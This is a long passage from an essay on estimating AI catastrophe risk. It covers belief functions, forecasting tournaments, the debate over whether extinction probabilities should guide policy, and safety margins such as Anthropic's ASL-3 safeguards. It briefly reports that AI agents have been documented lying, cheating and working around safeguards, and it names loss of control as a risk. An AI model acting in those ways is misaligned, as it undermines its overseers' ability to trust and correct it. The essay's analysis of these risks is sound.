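In 1984 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an example that critics still cite against Dempster's rule. One doctor gives a patient's meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. A second gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. They agree only on the tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the other 0.9999 falls on conflicting diagnoses. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting weight and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, giving a Belief of 1 in a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and assigns the other 0.9999 to ignorance, which reflects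 the doctors' disagreement but does little to help diagnose the patient.

*Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) treats such results as grounds for replacing the theory. Other researchers blame the inputs. Each doctor ruled out the other's main diagnosis by giving it no weight, and if both were right, only the tumour is left. Bayes's rule would give the same answer if the three diagnoses were equally likely at the start. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, reports the argument that Dempster's rule often gives reasonable results once analysts describe the problem properly.

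A small correction fixes the example. If there is a 1 per cent chance that each doctor's opinion is worthless, Belief in the tumour falls from 1 to about 0.015, and meningitis and concussion get about 0.49 each. *Zadeh Example*, part of the documentation of a statistics package, reworks the case following a 2005 reply by Rolf Haenni and gives a Plausibility for the tumour of only 0.019. The size of the change is still worrying. If two AI experts each named a different main route to catastrophe and agreed only that a third was remotely possible, the third could look certain or negligible depending on a percentage point of doubt about each expert.

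Both rules also assume independence, which is a harder condition to meet. If ten researchers read the same article and each assign the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85], either rule gives a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 0.80, although the evidence is still a single article. Dempster warned, in a passage Denœux quotes, that opinions based on overlapping experience do not count as independent. AI experts read one another's work, and the concerned group in the 2023 debate came largely through one network. The five simulated experts in SaferAI's study were all the same AI model.

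For evidence that overlaps in unknown ways, Denœux proposes a "cautious rule", under which counting the same evidence twice doesn't change the result. For Lohn's two experts at 15 and 20 per cent, with the rest of their weight on ignorance, it gives a Belief of 0.20 instead of 0.32. When experts have judged the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of their weights and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the same two percentages it gives a Belief of 0.17, whether the rest of the experts' weight is on certainty or ignorance. Logarithmic pooling seems a safer default for AI risk, though it doesn't give any added weight to evidence that really is separate.

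### What Belief measures

The theory's most thorough critic has been the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, interprets Belief as a "probability of provability", the chance that the available evidence is enough to prove a claim. Pearl accepts that people sometimes want to know this, for instance when planners ask whether they will be forced to change a design. But someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, which can be quite different from the chance of proving it faulty.

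The witness against Colonel Mustard shows how much belief can differ from probability. Lohn says that the probability of guilt must be above the witness's 80 per cent reliability, but this depends on what she does when she is unreliable. Suppose there are six equally likely suspects and 60 such cases, so that Mustard is guilty in 10. The witness is reliable in 48 cases and names Mustard in the 8 where he did it. In the other 12 she always names Mustard, out of spite, and is right in 2. She therefore accuses him 20 times and is right 10 times, so the probability of guilt is 50 per cent. If she had picked names at random when unreliable, it would be 83 per cent. Belief is 0.8 in both cases because, as Laskey explains in *Belief in Belief Functions* (2013), the theory does not condition on parts of the evidence for which nobody has specified probabilities. The same problem arises with an expert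 who would have predicted catastrophe, or a company that would have called its model safe, whatever the evidence.

Pearl's best-known objection is that someone who acted on Belief would pay for useless information. In his example, Mary has made a sandwich with either ham or turkey, Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin, and Paul gets $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul has a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever is in the sandwich, but his Belief in winning is zero, because neither heads nor tails would prove that he wins while the filling is unknown. If Mary tells him the filling, one side of the coin would prove it, and his Belief rises to 0.5 whether she says ham or turkey. If Paul acted on Belief, he would therefore pay to hear her answer even though both answers have the same effect, and Pearl warns that others could exploit this.

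Belief functions can also mishandle conditional probabilities, which make up most of a risk model. Suppose an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time against careless defenders and 70 per cent of the time against careful ones, and nobody knows which kind it will meet. Its chance of success must be at least 70 per cent. Pearl shows that the usual way of encoding these conditional probabilities as rules gives a Belief of only 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, because proving that the attack succeeds requires both rules to hold. Interval probabilities give the correct range of 70 to 90 per cent.

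Lohn quotes Pearl's praise of belief functions as a rich language for describing evidence, but Pearl's next sentence adds that the available methods for turning the evidence into decisions cannot use this richness. Supporters of the theory can answer with Philippe Smets's proposal, described in *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), to collect evidence as weights on sets and convert the weights to ordinary probabilities before making a decision. In the *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl asked whether so much detail was worth carrying if it all had to become a probability in the end.

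### Back to a single number

Smets's conversion differs from Lohn's. It divides the weight on each set equally among the outcomes in it, so a triplet's probability of catastrophe is C + I/2. The two methods can disagree badly:

| Triplet | Lohn: C/(C + N) | Smets: C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|
| The die, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33% | 42% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 50% |
| Sceptical group, [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 25% |
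| Expert with no evidence against, [0.15, 0, 0.85] | 100% | 57.5% |

With a risk limit of 1 per cent, a developer using the sceptics' triplet could release a model under Lohn's method but not under Smets's. Lohn's formula assumes that what nobody has seen resembles what has been seen. This is reasonable for a die if the visible faces were chosen at random. But if an expert assigns 15 per cent to catastrophe and the remaining 85 per cent to ignorance, the formula gives catastrophe a probability of 100 per cent. With complete ignorance it gives 0/0, which is undefined.

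The result of an even split depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes. If "catastrophe" is divided into three outcomes (an epidemic, a cyberattack and loss of control) and "no catastrophe" remains one, splitting the 0.996 in the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] evenly gives catastrophe a probability of about 75 per cent instead of 50. Sentz and Ferson object to even splits for a related reason. An expert on one of three components in a failed system might give it a 30 per cent chance of being the cause and know nothing about the other two. An even split would assign 35 per cent to each of those, which is a very precise figure for components the expert had not studied.

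### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians think separate methods for representing ignorance are unnecessary, because a distribution over probabilities already shows how much someone knows, as with the coin of unknown bias. Suppose two analysts both expect a safeguard to fail 25 per cent of the time, but one holds Beta(1, 3) and the other, after far more testing, holds Beta(100, 300). A failure in the next test raises the first analyst's estimate to 40 per cent and the second's only to 25.2 per cent. The distributions record the difference in evidence, can be updated by one agreed rule, give a single figure when a decision requires one, and avoid the problem with the sandwich.

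Lohn answers that a distribution imposes a structure the evidence rarely justifies. Two analysts who know nothing about how often a type of catastrophe follows a release could both claim to be neutral and still reach different estimates. One might treat every frequency between 0 and 1 as equally credible, which gives an average of 50 per cent. The other might treat every order of magnitude between one in a million and 1 as equally credible, which gives an average of about 7 per cent and a median of one in 1,000.

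A Bayesian can respond by doing the calculation with each distribution and reporting both results. This concedes much to Walley, whose intervals can be read as the range of answers from a set of distributions. The remaining dispute is whether the analyst must eventually settle on one distribution. Lohn's triplets also require precise numbers. An expert who cannot say whether a catastrophe has a probability of 0.1 or 1 per cent is unlikely to know whether their ignorance is 0.5 or 0.998, and no outcome could show that a report of 0.998 was wrong.

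Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to elicit as probabilities and may be less accurate, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities. The argument for using them is that they communicate better. Risk managers in other fields have been slow to adopt them. Kutej and Rass (2026) collected about 370 candidate publications for their review, *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, and found that probabilistic methods still predominate, although they consider evidence-based methods particularly suited to epistemic uncertainty.

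When Lohn wrote the brief, nobody appeared to have tried Belief and Plausibility on AI risk. The next study of disagreeing forecasters could add the two extra questions with little effort. If the sceptics and the concerned largely agreed about the evidence for catastrophe but disagreed about the evidence against it, they would know to spend their next eight weeks on the evidence against it.

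## The view that such probabilities should not guide policy, and the record of forecasts

Lohn wants policymakers to request more than one number when they ask about an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk at all.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should be able to justify its restrictions to people who reasonably disagree. Stopping companies from releasing models openly, for example, burdens both the companies and their users. In their view, a probability can't justify that burden unless the forecaster can explain where it comes from. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts in their own decisions. Their argument therefore applies more to a regulator enforcing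 a risk limit than to a developer's board, although a board's decision can also expose outsiders to risks they never accepted.

### No reference class and no theory

Forecasters can justify a probability by counting similar past cases, which they call a reference class. Car insurers do this with earlier drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20 per cent depending on which drivers they count. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research introduced superforecasters, points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent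 AI or lose control of it, which are the main things forecasters are unsure about.

Another way is to deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable law, because the unknowns concern technological progress and how people govern it. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much less certain than the physics of impacts and has no bearing on loss of control.

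The remaining option is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation, such as that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Carlsmith's six premises make this kind of reasoning easier to follow, but they would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, because the probability of each premise is also a judgement.

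### Whether anyone can show skill

A forecaster who cannot explain a probability might still point to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, with a thought experiment, that no track record could support forecasts of rare events. Forecasters F and G answer separate sets of questions, and the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never reports less than 1 per cent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

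When the true probability p is below G's minimum ε, G's expected Brier score is worse by (ε − p)². Averaged over all questions, the difference is

∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3

which is about 0.0000003 when ε is 1 per cent. Scores on individual questions vary by about 0.3 through chance. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each have to answer on the order of a trillion questions before F had a 95 per cent chance of the better average. With the logarithmic score, another common rule, it would take about a hundred million.

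These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the chance variation would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 500 unrelated risks that really have a one-in-a-million chance. If the forecaster were right, there would be a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one would happen, so a record with none would show the exaggeration.

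Researchers can therefore measure skill at forecasting rare events if they have enough such events. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they doubt that this skill carries over to forecasting extinction. An excellent record of forecasting elections, for example, would not make someone's prediction that aliens will land next year credible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that worry about extinction. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose a higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they put the burden of proof on people who want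 to restrict others' freedom.

### Policies that do not depend on the number

People raised similar objections in the public argument over Hubinger's estimate in September 2026. Harford suggests that people often make such forecasts for attention, reputation or small talk. Even an accurate forecast can be useless. Harford retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but had not thought seriously about whether that power would go into mainframes or into laptops and game consoles.

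Gold would like researchers to explain how things could go wrong without giving a probability. Shendruk adds that averaging many baseless estimates produces another baseless estimate, and that attention should go to the harm AI is already doing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists more than 1,600.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and to respond faster to new evidence. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call their approach resilience. It includes early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and helping software developers and other defenders use AI. A hospital with better network security, for example, is safer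 from ordinary criminals as well as from any future AI system.

A commenter on the 2024 essay replied that governments should also make sure their policies are good enough if the risk is high. Suppose a security programme costs $1 billion and prevents $2 billion of ordinary cybercrime, while delaying a new model costs $5 billion and has no benefit unless the model is dangerous. The programme passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test and the delay fails it. But if the model had a 5 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss that the delay would prevent, the delay would avoid an expected loss of $50 billion. A government that considers only policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible is in effect assuming that the risk is low.

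Another commenter pointed out that even a government willing to use these probabilities would need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which p(doom) does not measure. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. It is much harder to imagine AI development without any safety work, because companies need their systems to be controllable to sell them.

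### Cotra's reply

*Science and speculation* (Cotra, May 2026) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Cotra, a researcher at METR, is far more worried about extinction than they are but accepts much of what they say about standards of evidence. Courts exclude rumours even when a rumour is some evidence of guilt, because they need rules that work for people with biases and conflicts of interest. Science has strict rules, including peer review and reproducible experiments, for the same reason. These rules make science slower than an ideal reasoner would be, but they establish facts that people can accept whatever they believed beforehand.

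Cotra thinks that if governments relied less on science, they would probably adopt vaccine bans and other crank policies, and careful AI regulation would be much less likely. Cotra also agrees that the arguments about superintelligence are speculative, and that society is right to distinguish speculation from established science.

But speculative claims can be true. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. Cotra fears that the same standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When it tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, some programmers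 dropped out and others changed the tasks they worked on to avoid doing their normal work without AI.

Cotra proposes doing the science faster. Researchers now have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards, and with each new model, more researchers take catastrophic risks seriously. Cotra hopes scientists can agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time, but gives no probability that they will.

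Both sides want policy to rest on evidence that sceptics can accept, but they differ on what a government should do while that evidence is missing. Narayanan and Kapoor would leave development unrestricted, whereas Cotra considers waiting dangerous in itself. A government could compromise by requiring much less evidence before making companies report incidents than before banning a model, though neither side proposes this. Courts similarly require proof beyond reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction but usually only a balance of probabilities in a civil case.

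### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament is a good test of the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider it the best exercise of its kind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects related to catastrophic risk. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers.

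Because the organisers could not score forecasts of extinction against the outcome, they rewarded persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and correct guesses about what other participants would say, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Rewarding such guesses, called reciprocal scoring, has worked in some shorter-range studies. Narayanan and Kapoor object that if the tournament were repeated, participants could start from the published medians of 2022 and agree more closely without having learned anything.

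The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the population within five years.

| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note that this would be puzzling if the participants had been methodical Bayesians. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long term, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

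The medians may not represent experts in general. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51 per cent compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise and thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions.

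The wording of a question can also greatly change people's estimates. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another, which asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on people used to probabilities, but the organisers had not tested this.

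### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. Three of the four questions about these results concerned benchmark scores, and the fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

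| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a probability of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the same improvement in language models led to all four, so both groups were perhaps surprised only once, by the speed of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023 and found that other AI experts and superforecasters had also consistently underestimated progress.

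The participants did not underestimate every technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Combining forecasts is therefore more useful than Shendruk allows, at least for questions answered within a few years. It cannot remove an error that most forecasters share, such as underestimating AI progress.

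Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who gives these estimates any weight should trust forecasting experts over AI experts. The results also count against that recommendation, because the superforecasters did worse than the AI experts at predicting AI progress.

### AI forecasters

AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on short-range questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A typical question in spring 2026 was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the last gap could easily be due to chance. Individual humans still took the top four places that summer.

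Bots have also done well in open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that they held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems finished first and second in September.

A second comparison is harder to interpret. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. The institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. On some questions, forecasters could also see the current prediction market price, which is itself a forecast. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the price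 they were shown and none demonstrably beat it, so a system that copied the price would have ranked near the top.

Tetlock and others have also started to ask AI forecasters about disasters, in a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. Harford reports that the AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. A panel of human experts surveyed in May and June 2026 gave similar figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's median probability that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 as 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. The agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because AI models learn from what people write and may share their mistakes.

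### From next year to the end of the century

Good short-range forecasts show that a person or an AI system can find relevant evidence, weigh it sensibly and avoid overconfidence. Short-range forecasts may also reveal a correctable error, such as a habit of underestimating AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, however, accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-term risks, so it cannot help a reader choose between the estimates of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

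Waiting until 2100 would hardly help to judge between the two estimates either. The experts put the probability that humanity survives until then at 97 per cent, and the superforecasters at 99.62 per cent. Someone who considered the estimates equally credible today, and found humanity alive in 2100, should then give the superforecasters' estimate a credibility of only 50.7 per cent.

It is also unclear how much the mistake about AI progress affects the estimates of extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AI would match human abilities in general by 2070. Their median rose from 0.38 to 1 per cent, which is still only a third of the experts' figure. The experts surveyed in 2026 thought speed mattered more. Their median probability that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress.

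People on both sides of the dispute see value in forecasting nearer events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI milestones, if the milestone matters. They cite a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96 per cent chance of machines equalling human intelligence before 2040. Metaculus defined equality by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which shows little about whether AI could do people's jobs.

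### Checking a model of a catastrophe

A risk model built from many parts is even harder to check than a forecaster, because its final output may be a single probability for an event that has never happened. Jackson and colleagues list validation among the open problems in AI risk modelling. A record without catastrophes does little to distinguish a model that gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one that gave 1 in 100,000. A catastrophe would favour the first model by a factor of 100, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it. The model's estimate may also change the outcome. If a developer adds safeguards because of a high estimate and nothing happens, the estimate may have been wrong or the safeguards may have worked.

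Analysts can still back-test a model on lesser incidents by giving it only the information available at an earlier date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Cybercrime is a good candidate because there are yearly figures. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts surveyed in 2026 expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If losses keep doubling every three years, they will reach about $84 billion by then. Since individual forecasters failed to beat trend-following rules in the earlier tournament, the experts' lower figures deserve some suspicion.

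A successful back-test would support the model's treatment of ordinary crime but not necessarily its estimate for a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 AI incidents a year cause at least $1 million of damage, and the frequency of larger ones follows the rule

incidents per year causing at least x = 1,000 × (x / $1 million)^(−α)

If α is 1, an incident costing at least $1 trillion happens once in 1,000 years. If α is 0.7, it happens about once in 16 years, and if α is 1.3, about once in 63,000 years. Data on small incidents might not be enough to tell these values apart, and the rule might not hold for large ones. Astronomers have physical reasons to trust a similar extrapolation for asteroids.

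Sensitivity analysis shows how wrong an input would have to be to change a decision. For example, a model might multiply 10 attempted attacks a year by a 0.2 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent chance that a successful attack becomes a catastrophe. The result is 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the decision changes when any one input is five times too low, or when two are each about 2.2 times too low. A developer can then ask whether errors of that size are plausible. The analysis cannot reveal a pathway missing from the model, because it varies only the inputs already there.

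Analysts can also check whether a model's rankings stay the same when its inputs change. This fits Murray and colleagues' advice to use their model mainly for comparisons. Suppose one safeguard halves a cyberattack risk of 1 in 1,000, and another removes 80 per cent of an epidemic risk of 1 in 2,000. If both disasters would be equally bad, the first safeguard prevents slightly more harm. It still prevents more if both risks are ten times higher than the model assumes, but if only the epidemic risk is doubled, the second safeguard prevents more.

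The 2022 tournament is a real example of a fairly stable ranking. The two groups' medians for AI extinction differed by a factor of eight, but both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among different existential risks. However, when the organisers asked again after the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on such risks, the superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear weapons.

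## The view that uncertainty calls for safety margins or guarantees

A government that gives extinction probabilities no weight, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise, still has to decide what developers must do before a release. When safety engineers cannot estimate a danger well, they have long set requirements that apply whatever the best estimate is, by limiting the worst possible damage, adding layers of protection, or demanding proof where a failure would be intolerable. People who want the same for AI think ignorance about a model should count against releasing it.

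A limit on damage can be simple. Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a firm with a card that the bank blocks after $500 a day. In 30 days the agent cannot spend more than $15,000, whether it is honest, confused or under an attacker's control. The firm doesn't have to estimate how likely the agent is to misbehave, though it does have to be sure that the bank enforces the limit. This reasoning is close to the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome.

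Few AI harms have such a cap. Developers can instead use several safeguards, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them, although one weakness may make several fail at once. Some people want a prohibition for the gravest harms. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat certain risks as intolerable rather than try to manage them.

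### Fixed rules and probabilities in older industries

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed rules with probabilities.

American nuclear rules have long required a plant's emergency cooling to keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) after a complete break in the largest coolant pipe, even if one component of the safety system also fails. The requirement applies however unlikely the break is. Operators also calculate how often the reactor core would suffer damage, and regulators compare the result with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. An operator who uses such a calculation to justify changing the plant must show that the added risk is small and, separately, that enough safety margin and layers of defence remain.

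Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is a probability. Regulators derived it from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with the aircraft's own systems causing about a tenth of them. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 potentially catastrophic ways to fail, and divided the allowance equally:

(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

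The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, and an aircraft's total risk can be higher.

Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Even if a manufacturer calculates that a valve will fail once in ten billion hours, it cannot let the aircraft's safety depend on that valve alone. For software, regulators require a more rigorous development process where an error would have worse consequences, and they do not ask for a failure probability. Showing by testing that software fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

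These rules still depend on judgement. An automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The single-failure rule did not apply because Boeing had rated a malfunction of that system as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond within seconds. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

A reactor at least has a largest pipe, and engineers can design for its breaking. General-purpose AI systems have no such agreed worst case.

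### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the level at which one acts and the level thought to be dangerous. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged that its previous best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below this threshold.

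Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards. The model was clearly better than its predecessors at some tasks that stand in for weapons work, including acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. This evidence did not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic observed that such judgements take longer as models get closer to it. The company released Opus 4 under its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" while it continued testing. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky."

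This decision placed the burden of proof on showing safety. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices illustrates the effect, because it left open whether AI had no effect on their success rate or more than doubled it. Given that result, a developer that considers a doubling dangerous would add safeguards if it had to rule one out, but not if it acted only on proof of danger. With four times as many participants and the same estimate, the upper end of the interval would fall to about 1.9 times the success rate without AI. The developer could then drop the safeguards, so the rule gives developers a reason to learn more.

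The stricter level added AI classifiers that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around them. To prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its secure systems. Such a limit sets a worst-case bound on how quickly the weights could be stolen. If they filled a terabyte and only a gigabyte could leave each hour, a thief would need about six weeks.

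Anthropic expected the safeguards to block some legitimate questions and to need moderately more computing power, and it could remove them if further tests cleared the model. Acting on a doubt was therefore fairly easy, but it would have been much harder if the only safe response had been to cancel the model.

### Standards of evidence in 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, for instance that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model.

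Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

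The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. If their case depends heavily on comparison with the risks from other companies' models, the board and a separate trust must also approve it. The policy acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. METR and Anthropic, for example, disagreed over the "very low" rating for automated research.

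OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more explicit about margins. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. It will not deploy a model unless the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", allowing for "appropriate safety margins", but the rule gives no number for either. OpenAI has since begun rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

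Most developers also describe in words the point at which a model becomes dangerous. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds for hacking ability that developers had published by January 2026.

| Developer | A model crosses the threshold if it |
|---|---|
| Google | gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
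| Amazon | gives a moderately skilled person "material uplift", beyond public tools, in finding and exploiting valuable flaws |
| Microsoft ("High") | gives "meaningful uplift" to low- or medium-skilled attackers in highly destructive attacks |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | can, without human help, exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets |
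| Magic, a start-up | makes finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert, among other criteria |

Only Magic's threshold contains a number. Two experts could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether its uplift is "meaningful".

### Astra

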